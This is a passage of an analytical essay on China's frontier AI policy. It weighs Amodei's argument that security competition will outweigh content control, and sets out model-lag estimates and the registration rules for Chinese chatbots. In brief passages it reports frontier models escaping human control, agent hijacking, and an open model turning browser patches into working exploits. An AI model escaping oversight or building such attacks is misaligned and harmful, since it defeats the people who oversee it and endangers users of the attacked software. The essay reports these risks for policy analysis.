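# Whether security competition or content control shapes China's approach to frontier AI

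## Who makes and governs frontier AI in China

The Chinese Communist Party wants to control what people in China read and write, and its regulators restrict what artificial intelligence (AI) services may show them. The Party also wants China to be strong against other states, above all the United States, and sees AI as one source of that strength. Foreign developers deciding how fast to build, or how seriously to take a Chinese rival, want to know which aim will prevail when the two conflict.

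### Models, chips and weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The distinction is harder to keep in Chinese, where the usual term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI". Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on China's economy and security, takes the term to mean broadly capable systems that officials value for such things as factory productivity, with no claim that they equal a human mind. The government's 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy to 2030, has a line about exploring the development of AGI, as Paul Triolo of the Asia Society translates it in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a set of expert comments on the plan. On Luong's reading, the line may commit Beijing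 to much less than pursuing human-level AI.

Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. This takes compute, meaning chips and data centres. Among 2025 models with public compute figures, Luong puts the training of the American model Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about 33 times as many as the 1.5 × 10²⁵ or so for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Part of the difference is due to US export controls, which limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

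A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, as the leading American companies mostly do, or it can release an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Most of the well-known Chinese models are open-weight.

Developers can also save effort through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, has reported large-scale distillation of its models by three Chinese developers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar reports. Sources disagree about how much of China's progress this explains. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) treats distillation as probably a partial factor, since Chinese developers also publish technical advances that American AI leaders recognise as real. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026),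 in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, attributes "much" of the apparent progress to distillation. The committees are campaigning for measures against Chinese models, which is a reason to favour Brookings' more cautious estimate, though neither document establishes how much of the progress came from distillation.

Training a model and offering it to the public are separate acts. Training produces a file, which the company can use for its own research, supply to a factory or an army unit, publish, or build into a chatbot for millions of people. China's content restrictions apply mainly to services for the public. Before launching a chatbot, a company must complete a security assessment and filing (registration, for short). A regulator can therefore delay a chatbot while the company continues training models, so weak consumer products do not by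 themselves show that a country lacks strong models.

### The Party and the state

The Party's leadership, General Secretary Xi Jinping and the Politburo of senior officials around him, sets the general line and can overrule every other body described here. It clearly cares about AI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing for DigiChina, counted 52 mentions of AI in the new Five-Year Plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. It is harder to tell from the leadership's public statements what it wants AI for. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that Xi told a Shanghai conference in July 2026 that no single country should dominate AI, called for early-warning and emergency systems to keep it under human control, and criticised the overuse of national security arguments. But the speech is weak evidence of priorities at home, because Xi was addressing foreign guests the day after 29 countries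 had signed up to a new AI organisation based in Shanghai.

Under the leadership, the State Council (China's cabinet) runs the ministries. The most important for growth are the National Development and Reform Commission, which does the economic planning, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Both want diffusion, the spread of AI through factories, hospitals and offices. The State Council made diffusion the organising aim of its AI policy with the "AI+" initiative of August 2025.

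The planners can block projects mostly through their control over funding and construction. In recent years local governments raced to build data centres to meet digital targets, often with little regard for demand or grid capacity, according to Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China. Schaefer reads the new plan as an attempt by the central government to take back decisions about where data centres are built. Local governments can still offer large incentives. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by as much as half. Local governments want investment and Beijing's approval, and they can raise or lower the price of computing, but they do not set the direction of AI policy.

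The Ministry of Commerce has recently gained a role in governing AI too. On 16 October 2026, it and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted, most of them concerning AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 bans and 26 items that would need a licence. The draft was opened for comment for a month, but one requirement took effect immediately. Companies must register before they sell or license such technology abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. ChinaTalk points out that it is unclear what counts as exporting a model. This matters a great deal for developers that publish their weights worldwide.

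The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and public AI services, and answers to a Party commission that Xi chairs. Registration gives it the most direct veto that any body holds over a chatbot. One might expect the CAC to speak for content control and nothing else, but its officials now talk about more than that. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a deputy head of one of its bureaus, listed five kinds of AI risk, which Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* set out:

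- flaws inherent in the technology
- frontier models that escape control or find weaknesses in other systems
- AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own)
- misuse
- "technological hegemony"

The list placed illegal content under misuse. Wang used "hegemony" to mean foreign export controls, misleading test reports about other countries' models, and the use of training data to spread a country's own values. Global Times is a Party newspaper, so this is a message the CAC wanted people to hear. Even so, the CAC, which regulates content, chose to include rivalry with other states on its list.

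The bodies that control AI and those that promote it sometimes work together. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents. It requires developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour, and names "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*.

The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency, treats AI as a matter of espionage and sabotage. In September 2026 the minister, Chen Yixin, warned in a government outlet that the strongest American systems might seriously endanger the networks that China's essential services run on, and he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, Outlook India reported. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that Chen wanted a comprehensive risk-prevention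 system soon. Because the MSS investigates spying and leaks but does not license products, its power over developers comes through their people, data and foreign contacts.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Party, not the government. It wants AI for military use, an aim already in the state's 2017 AI plan, and it influences developers mainly as a possible customer. How close particular companies are to the PLA is disputed. The House committees' joint report devotes an annex to the PLA's Cyberspace Force and Zhipu, one of the main developers.

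### The developers

Private companies build most of the models. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, startled the industry in January 2025 with R1, a cheap model close to the frontier. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi. Zhipu, which came out of Tsinghua University and trades abroad as Z.ai, makes the GLM models. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to listed organisations. MiniMax raised $619 million when it went public in Hong Kong. Larger technology groups such as Tencent and ByteDance also develop models.

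Calling the leading developers "private" needs some qualification, because state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help them bear heavy losses, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The state also depends on these companies. Officials who want frontier models need their engineers, and no ministry has shown that it can do without them. Ben Murphy, who manages translation at a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the new Five-Year Plan promises leading companies more autonomy in choosing technical routes on state-funded projects and a larger part in national decisions about technology.

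Chinese developers want customers, chips and the respect of their peers. They differ on whether they want AGI. Brookings finds much less talk of AGI in China than in the United States and names two exceptions, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu. Their companies are among the country's strongest developers, so these exceptions matter more than their number suggests.

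A developer can also withhold its model's weights. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 as a closed model, available only through its own service, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

### How far behind the Chinese models are

The most recent estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). For each important open-weight model, it identifies the day when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a general index, which puts results from many tests on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and by December its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

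The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and by this method it grows by a day for every day without a new release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the leading Chinese developer was ahead of every American developer that publishes weights.

The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, ranks Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on an index of cyber skills. Its score matched the level that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

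The two results concern different models at different dates, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 19 days after Barry's analysis. They may also use different standards. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, while Barry compares with the closed frontier in general. Barry's standard is higher if that includes systems like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company withheld from general release.

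But the subject of the tests probably matters most. Epoch AI (2026) found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May. The organisation has measured a longer lag in cyber skills, though it took the two measurements some months apart.

The measured lag of open models also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that compared results on 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, on purpose or by accident, so public tests may understate the lag.

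The most pessimistic official figure for China comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which in May 2026 placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and judged that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that the report had a political agenda, and cited an independent index on which the gap had held fairly steady. Politics may have played a part, but the model also did worse in the centre's private testing than in DeepSeek's own technical report, as the LessWrong comparison would lead one to expect from an honest test.

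Two more estimates come from outside the US government. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cyber tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that the lag, which was six to ten months for most of 2025, has since shrunk. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, based its estimate in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

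| Estimate | Date (2026) | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Barry | October | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI | July | Cyber tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | May | General index, average since January | 4 months |
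| US government centre, in The Decoder | May | Tests in five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |

These numbers suggest a lag of three to four months in general ability and about half a year in cyber skills. A model half a year behind is still a capable tool that anyone can use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

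All but one of the estimates compare open models as a class with closed ones, and the exception tested a single open-weight model. They approximate the gap between China and the United States only because Chinese developers make the best open models. A closed Chinese model such as Qwen4-Max could be nearer to the frontier than any open model. The estimates also exclude models that companies in either country have trained but not released, which could make the true gap larger or smaller.

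## Amodei's argument and its five premises

*Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Dwarkesh Patel's two-hour podcast interview from August 2023, includes about four minutes on China. One of Amodei's answers, less than a minute long, bears directly on whether Beijing's desire for strength will outweigh its desire for control.

Patel began by asking why Chinese companies had underperformed. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had once run a group on scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models improve with more compute and data. Amodei had worked for Baidu for a year, but in an American lab under the computer scientist Andrew Ng, and had never gone to China. Chinese companies seemed to him to have cared more about products than about basic research on scaling. He thought the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had spurred them into action, and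 that they were now trying hard to close a substantial American lead.

Then Patel asked how China thinks about AGI, including safety and misuse. "I don't really have a sense," Amodei replied, and he left safety and misuse aside. He was worried that other people were saying China would not develop such AI because its leaders like stability, or because they would restrict it until it suited the Party. Amodei granted that this "might be true in the short term and for consumer products". But he argued that if the state's basic incentives were national security and power, those incentives would become apparent sooner or later. If China's leaders saw AI as a source of national power, they would at least try whatever worked best, which "could lead them in the direction of AGI".

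Amodei cited no Chinese documents, officials or budgets. He inferred what China might do from what states generally want. That is reasonable without specific knowledge of China, but the evidence for each step has to come from elsewhere.

### The case Amodei was answering

Amodei did not say whose view he had in mind. Two months earlier, *Foreign Affairs* had published a related and more careful argument, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), in which Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding sought to reassure Americans who feared that regulating AI at home would give China the lead. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had raised that fear in the Senate in May.

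Most of their evidence concerned Chinese labs' ability. Chinese researchers told them that the country's language models trailed the best American ones by at least two or three years. WuDao 2.0, a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had drawn praise in 2021 for having ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. Baidu showed only recorded examples when it launched Ernie Bot. The three authors found 17 Chinese models that used Nvidia's chips and only three that used Chinese ones. Chinese labs also relied so heavily on foreign research that a slowdown abroad would probably slow them too.

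Censorship was one more burden. Users can raise any subject with a language model, and the methods for keeping it off forbidden subjects are blunt, so a company that fears punishment has to make its model much less useful to be safe. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models aren't allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Draft rules from April 2023 would also have required developers to verify that their training data was true.

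All this concerns what Chinese companies could do in 2023, not what Beijing wanted. A government can want AGI badly even if its industry lags. The disagreement was also smaller than it looks, because the article allowed that China might improve and Amodei agreed that America was well ahead. Toner, Xiao and Ding argued that Americans had time to regulate, while Amodei warned against relying on Chinese restrictions to keep China from competing.

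The article put the lag at two or three years in mid-2023, but by December 2026 it had shrunk to about three months, on Raschka's estimate. So restrictions on speech did not keep Chinese models years behind. But this does not prove Amodei right about motives, because companies that only wanted customers could have closed the gap without any push from a state seeking power.

### The argument step by step

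Amodei's few sentences contain five premises:

1. Content restrictions bind consumer products, and mainly in the short term.
2. The state's basic incentives are security and power.
3. Sooner or later, China's leaders will see AI as a source of national power.
4. A state that sees AI this way will at least try whatever is most effective.
5. The most effective thing could be AGI.

This list is a little stronger than what Amodei said. He stated the claims about incentives and about seeing AI as power only as "if" clauses. His "sooner or later" referred to when the incentives would become clear, and he gave no date by which Beijing would take AI seriously. Anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about China has to assert both claims and defend them.

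Suppose, for illustration, that premises 2, 3 and 4 each have an 80% chance of being true, and that there is also an 80% chance that AGI is the most effective route to power. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. They are probably positively correlated, which would make it higher. A 41% chance is too low to forecast that China will pursue AGI, but more than enough to refute the claim that the Party's censorship of chatbots will keep China from trying. Amodei's conclusion in 2023 was a warning against that kind of complacency. He did not predict when China would try, how hard, or with what success.

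The premise about consumer products is partly about scope and partly about time. On scope, evidence for it would include rules that don't apply to research, factories or the army, and strong models that companies train but never offer to the public. Evidence against it would include a regulator stopping a training run, or censorship making models worse at mathematics or engineering. On time, the premise is stronger if companies find the rules easier to satisfy each year, and weaker if the rules tighten as models improve. Tightening is quite possible, because an AGI's output may be harder to control than a chatbot's.

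Premise 2 is ambiguous because "security" in Party doctrine includes both political security, meaning the safety of Communist Party rule and the socialist system, and external security, meaning safety from other states and strength against them. If the premise covers both, it is almost certainly true, but it no longer helps Amodei, because political security is the reason for the content restrictions. His argument requires external security to prevail when the two conflict. The premise should therefore be judged by cases where leaders had to choose between control at home and strength abroad, and by whether they chose strength.

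Premise 3 is about perception. Leaders' speeches and plans would support it if they tied frontier models, not just AI in general, to military strength or international standing, and if spending reflected that. Plans and budgets that treated AI as a way to run factories better would count against it. But the phrase "sooner or later" makes the premise almost impossible to disprove, since Beijing could treat AI as an industrial tool one year and change its mind the next. A fair test needs a deadline, and more than three years have now passed.

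The words "at least try" make premise 4 easy to satisfy. A modest state institute for AGI research would be enough, and so would a crash programme on the scale of a moon landing, though the two would have very different consequences for everyone else. A record of Beijing copying what worked for its rivals, even when this upset powerful people at home, would support the premise. Evidence that leaders knew of an effective measure but didn't try it because a ministry or Party organ stood to lose would weaken it. Leaders can also misjudge what is effective.

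The last premise seems to me the weakest as a claim about Beijing, because it depends on what leaders believe about the technology.

In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding argues that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy than from inventing it, and that China is poor at spreading it. A leader who accepted this could want power, see AI as a source of it, do what works best, and still fund diffusion instead of AGI. One sign of which Beijing favors would be whether it sends scarce chips to a few enormous training runs or to thousands of hospitals and factories.

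### Rivalry or domestic politics

Amodei's reasoning resembles structural realism, a theory of international relations that the political scientist Kenneth Waltz made famous. No world government protects states from one another, so each has to look after itself. A state that ignores a weapon or an industry that its rivals exploit will be at a disadvantage, so states tend to copy what works, whatever their ideology. If the theory is right, a one-party state that censors and a democracy that doesn't will end up treating AI in much the same way once enough depends on it.

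A rival family of theories holds that what a state does abroad depends on who rules it, what threatens their hold on power, and which ministries and companies win the internal arguments. A party that fears its own public more than foreign militaries may pass up a powerful technology, or build only the versions it can control. The two kinds of theory often predict the same behaviour, and their predictions differ only when domestic control and national strength conflict.

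Realism also implies that American efforts to stay ahead in AI may provoke China to compete harder, which is awkward for Americans who cite it. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look aggressive to another, which then arms itself. Something like this may be happening. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that a top Chinese security official had accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their lead in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. A Chinese push that follows American chip controls is poor evidence that China would have raced anyway. Beijing did start its big chip programmes years before the controls, but chips go into phones and cars as well as AI.

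### From "could" to "by default"

By February 2025, Amodei was no longer stating his argument conditionally. In an interview with Jordan Schneider (2025) for *ChinaTalk*, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, he said that the United States and China were in a "Hobbesian international anarchy", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who described life without a common ruler as a war of all against all. One law can restrain every American company at once, but no such law binds Washington and Beijing. He said that "by default" the two countries would "race to build it as fast as they can".

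Amodei told Schneider that truly compelling evidence of danger to all countries might change things, and that without it agreements might make AI perhaps 10% safer. He had heard second-hand that Chinese officials had shown little interest in safety talks. He also said that he was no China expert, and that his whole view would be different if China had liberalised. That last remark fits the domestic theories better than the realist one. Amodei expects a race because of anarchy between states, but he fears a Chinese victory because of China's form of government. These views are compatible, but anyone who thinks a state's form of government matters so much to how it uses AI should be open to the possibility that it also affects whether the state races.

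The main change since 2023 was DeepSeek. Amodei now counted one Chinese company alongside three to five American ones that could build models at or near the frontier. DeepSeek's progress was good evidence of what a Chinese company could do, but much weaker evidence of what the state wanted, because the company was private. A month later, in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he gave a more general reason for expecting a race. He said AI might have more economic and military value than everything else put together, and he found it hard to imagine either side slowing down much. He was more hopeful about narrow cooperation against models that act on their own in harmful ways.

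Patel interviewed Amodei again in early 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He asked why America and China shouldn't both have a "country of geniuses in a data center", Amodei's phrase for AI that outperforms top experts in most fields. Amodei asked whether he meant why it won't happen or why it shouldn't, and Patel meant the latter. So they discussed the dangers of a war that starts because each side expects to win, or of repression that nobody can end. They hardly discussed whether China would seek such AI, the subject of their 2023 exchange.

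Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) states as fact that the Party is "highly motivated to establish China as the leading AI power" and that its leaders already act on the premise that frontier AI will shape the military balance. It cites tens of billions of dollars of state investment in AI and semiconductors, the PLA's plans for an AI-enabled force, and the PLA's purchases of commercial Chinese models. Anthropic thinks China's success depends on compute, and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In one of the paper's two scenarios for 2028, tighter controls give American models a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, Washington fails to act and China is roughly level with the United States.

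The 2026 paper also treats political control as a reason for the Party to want AI, because rulers have always needed human enforcers for surveillance and repression, and powerful AI might remove that need. In the 2023 version of the argument, political control was something that might slow Chinese AI. If AI strengthens control at home as well as power abroad, the two aims conflict less often, and premise 2 no longer has to settle which one takes priority. But AI for watching citizens need not be AGI, and a wish to be the "leading AI power" could mean leading in robots and factories.

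A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that AI was likely to become any nation's dominant source of military and economic power, and that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If he is right, Beijing has a strong reason to recognize AI's importance. Premise 3 requires that Beijing does recognize it, but the essay is about the technology and contains little about what Chinese leaders believe.

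The sceptics' argument had also changed. Toner, Xiao and Ding had said that China was behind, but The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argued that China was not trying for AGI and that its AI strategy put long-term development first. This directly contradicts Amodei's later claim that China will race by default, but not his 2023 argument, because a country that isn't racing today could start tomorrow. The later version makes a stronger empirical claim than the first, so Chinese conduct can more easily prove it wrong.

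### Ding's charge of dogma

Ding answered the May paper about two weeks later in his newsletter. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company to a church, at some length, and accuses it of confidence without a basis in fact. Ding lists seven assumptions that he considers unfounded:

- Transformative AI will arrive within about two years, so the contest turns on what happens in that window.
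- Its military and economic uses will spread almost at once.
- If Chinese models come close to American ones, China will win on adoption.
- The world faces only two scenarios.
- A Chinese lab that built a model like Anthropic's Mythos would have given the Party first access to it.
- Chinese labs depend on large-scale distillation.
- A close race discourages responsible development.

Ding's objection to the two scenarios is strong. The paper leaves out a future in which China keeps near-frontier models, uses them mostly in industry and never seriously attempts AGI, which is close to what the sceptics expect. His objection about timing is weaker. In January 2025 Amodei forecast 2026 or 2027, and the new paper says 2028. But a delay of a year or so is much shorter than the decade or more that Ding offers as an alternative, and Amodei can point out that in four years AI went from barely writing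 a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Anthropic and Ding disagree most about how fast AI spreads. Anthropic says that a regime could deploy a new military capability in weeks. Ding found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He adds that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and that even a team of three engineers at OpenAI had to spend its Fridays for a time cleaning up poor AI output. But Anthropic reports that after getting access to Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Finding software bugs doesn't require rebuilding factories or retraining soldiers, so a timescale of weeks is believable for hacking but much less so for reorganising an army.

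Some of Ding's replies are weaker. He concedes "some validity" to the worry about first access, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might require a lab to share what its model finds, though he thinks the rules are vague. On distillation, he cites Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. The settlement has no bearing on how much Chinese labs rely on distillation, though it may be fair to cite it when questioning the company's standing to complain.

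Oddly, the list leaves out the claim about Beijing's motives, which the word "dogma" fits best. Elsewhere in the paper, Anthropic discusses the objection that chip controls might spur Chinese innovation and calls estimates of the American lead "necessarily uncertain". But it supports its claim about motive with a few sentences, does not consider that the Party's fear of losing control might slow it down, and names nothing that would show the motive to be weaker than Anthropic thinks. Ding's work on diffusion could have led him to this criticism, since a state that expects AI to bring benefits over decades has less reason to rush for AGI.

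### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said

The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have talked more about China's speed and skill than about its aims. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that if regulation slowed American industry, "China or somebody else" could make faster progress. That argument applies to any fast competitor, whatever its aims. Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Altman backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Amodei, however, said the hardest dilemma would come if China did not follow.

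American companies also have their own reasons to talk about a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration and the next day ran a full-page advertisement telling the president that America must win the "AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen used the Chinese threat to argue against safety regulation. Amodei has used it differently, telling Schneider that chip controls might give America a two-year lead, and that it could use six months of that to make its systems safe. Anthropic would still gain from controls that hold back its Chinese competitors, which is a good reason to check its claims about Beijing but doesn't make them false.

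Google DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, has seen less of a challenge from China. At Davos in January 2026 he said that Chinese companies were about six months behind and very good at catching up with the frontier, but had not yet shown that they could innovate beyond it, according to El Español's *Demis Hassabis, CEO de Google DeepMind* (2026). If he is right, China might reach AGI soon after an American company did, but would be unlikely to get there first, however much its leaders wanted to.

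Hassabis has also kept asking for cooperation. In Dagens PS's *Han är vassast på AI* he called for more international coordination on safety, while admitting geopolitics made it very hard. On 1 December 2026 he endorsed the British prime minister's view that regulating and governing AI is very important. 新浪网's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026) presented this as a call for the world to manage AI's risks together. Such a call makes most sense if Beijing might accept limits on what it builds, a more hopeful guess about its motives than Anthropic's.

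## What the content restrictions require and whom they bind

Amodei expected content restrictions to matter mainly for consumer products. China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures that took effect on 15 August 2023, largely match that expectation, since they apply to services for the public and not to research. But a company usually trains one model and sells it in many forms, so a rule about its chatbot can also affect how it trains the model.

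### Who falls under the Interim Measures

Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) covers services that generate text, pictures, audio, video or other content for the public inside China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A lab can therefore train a frontier model for its own research, and a steelmaker can run one in its plant, without registering anything. A Chinese company could also stay outside the rules by selling a service only to customers abroad. The article doesn't mention the army, but an army unit that uses a model for planning isn't offering a service to the public either.

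The Measures reach somewhat beyond consumer products. Article 22 counts as a provider any company that offers its model through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model, so a developer with no chatbot of its own can fall under the rules. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company's AI been filed?"), a lawyers' guide from August 2026, distinguishes tools by their audience. A question-answering tool for a company's own staff is in principle outside the Measures, but a company that builds such a tool into its public website may become a provider.

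Article 4 imposes a political duty on providers and users to adhere to the "core socialist values", the Party's official list of twelve values, including prosperity, harmony and patriotism. They must not incite subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system, damage the national image, or undermine national unity and social stability. The same clause bans obscenity, the promotion of terrorism and "false and harmful information". Other clauses cover discrimination, copyright and privacy, which also concern regulators in most countries.

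Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly that it could sway people or help them organise. In *AI in Chains*, a late 2023 critique, Ciel Qi expected officials to read this so broadly that any provider serving the public would have to file.

Article 7 requires providers to train on lawfully obtained data and base models, get consent for personal information, and take "effective measures" to make their training data more accurate and diverse. Under Article 19, they must explain the data's source, scale and type to inspectors who ask. These duties apply only to companies that serve the public, but nearly all the leading Chinese developers do. Where no other law sets a punishment, Article 21 allows regulators to issue warnings, criticize the provider publicly and order it to correct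 the fault. In serious cases they can suspend the service, but the Measures do not provide for stopping a training run.

### From the April draft to the July text

The CAC alone published a first draft on 11 April 2023. Three months later it issued the final version jointly with six other bodies. Readers can see the main differences by comparing the final version with the draft, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*.

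| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to improve it |
| Forbidden output | Providers retrain the model, or use similar means, within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline for the correction |
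| Users | Must give their real identity | Registered users sign a service agreement |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | None of its own |

The change in scope is harder to judge. In the English translation, the draft applies to the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products as well as to public services, so the July exemption would narrow the rules considerably. But the Chinese sentence can also mean developing or using such products *in order to* serve the public. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* calls the words "to the public" an important addition, although they were already in the draft. The explicit exemption was new, and it may have lifted a restriction on research or only clarified that there wasn't one.

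Several groups wanted a milder text. Sun and Zeng note in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that companies and legal experts commented publicly on the draft before the consultation closed on 10 May. *China's censors back down on generative AI*, an analysis by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, reports that Chinese AI experts called for major revisions to the clauses on accurate training data. No company could vouch for the truth of billions of items. Models also sometimes produce false statements however good their data is, so no developer could meet the requirement for "true and accurate" output.

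Other parts of the government also had a say. The China Project notes that the issuing bodies are listed with the economic planners and the science ministry above the industry and police ministries, and takes this as a sign of emphasis on innovation. MERICS adds that American export controls had been constraining Chinese developers since October 2022, and that the CAC was regulating a field in which China was competing with the United States. The law professor Wang Liming argued in 2023 that China's greatest danger was falling behind technologically.

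It is uncertain how much the companies and the ministries each contributed to the changes. The CAC adopted the Measures at its own meeting on 23 May, less than two weeks after the consultation closed, and the joint order is dated 10 July. The companies may have persuaded the CAC in May, or the ministries may have obtained changes afterwards.

The CAC gave up much less on politics than on accuracy. It withdrew demands that were technically impossible or very expensive, but kept or extended the political ones. The final list of forbidden content drops a vague item about upsetting the economic or social order, but adds content that harms national security and interests, the national image or social stability. The final rules also add a duty to report illegal content to the authorities. The fines they removed were small, at most about $15,000.

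### One chatbot's way through registration

The Measures give little detail on how a company shows that its model is acceptable, but two technical texts do. The first is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) by TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The main numbers are the same in both texts.

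A start-up that wants to launch a chatbot must sample each website or dataset for "illegal and unhealthy" information before collecting training data from it. If such information makes up more than 5% of the content, the start-up may not collect from that source. It must sample again after collection, and may not train on any source that then exceeds 5%. If it uses foreign data, it must combine this "reasonably" with Chinese data, but neither text gives a ratio.

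A list of 31 risks determines which content counts as bad. Eight come under core socialist values, including subversion, separatism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to sensitive uses such as medical advice and don't count when a start-up screens its data.

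The start-up then filters all its documents and checks the result. Its staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen documents, and 96% must be clean. Software scans at least a tenth of the collection, here 5 million documents, and 98% must pass.

The start-up next writes at least 2,000 test questions designed to draw out bad answers, with at least 50 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 questions, so it can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. It has people judge the answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random, and uses software to judge the answers to at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

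It also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer, including some on China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". The start-up draws at least 300 questions from each bank, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first and no more than 5% of those from the second.

| Check | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures the start-up can afford |
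|---|---|---|---|
| People read training documents | 4,000 | 96% clean | 160 |
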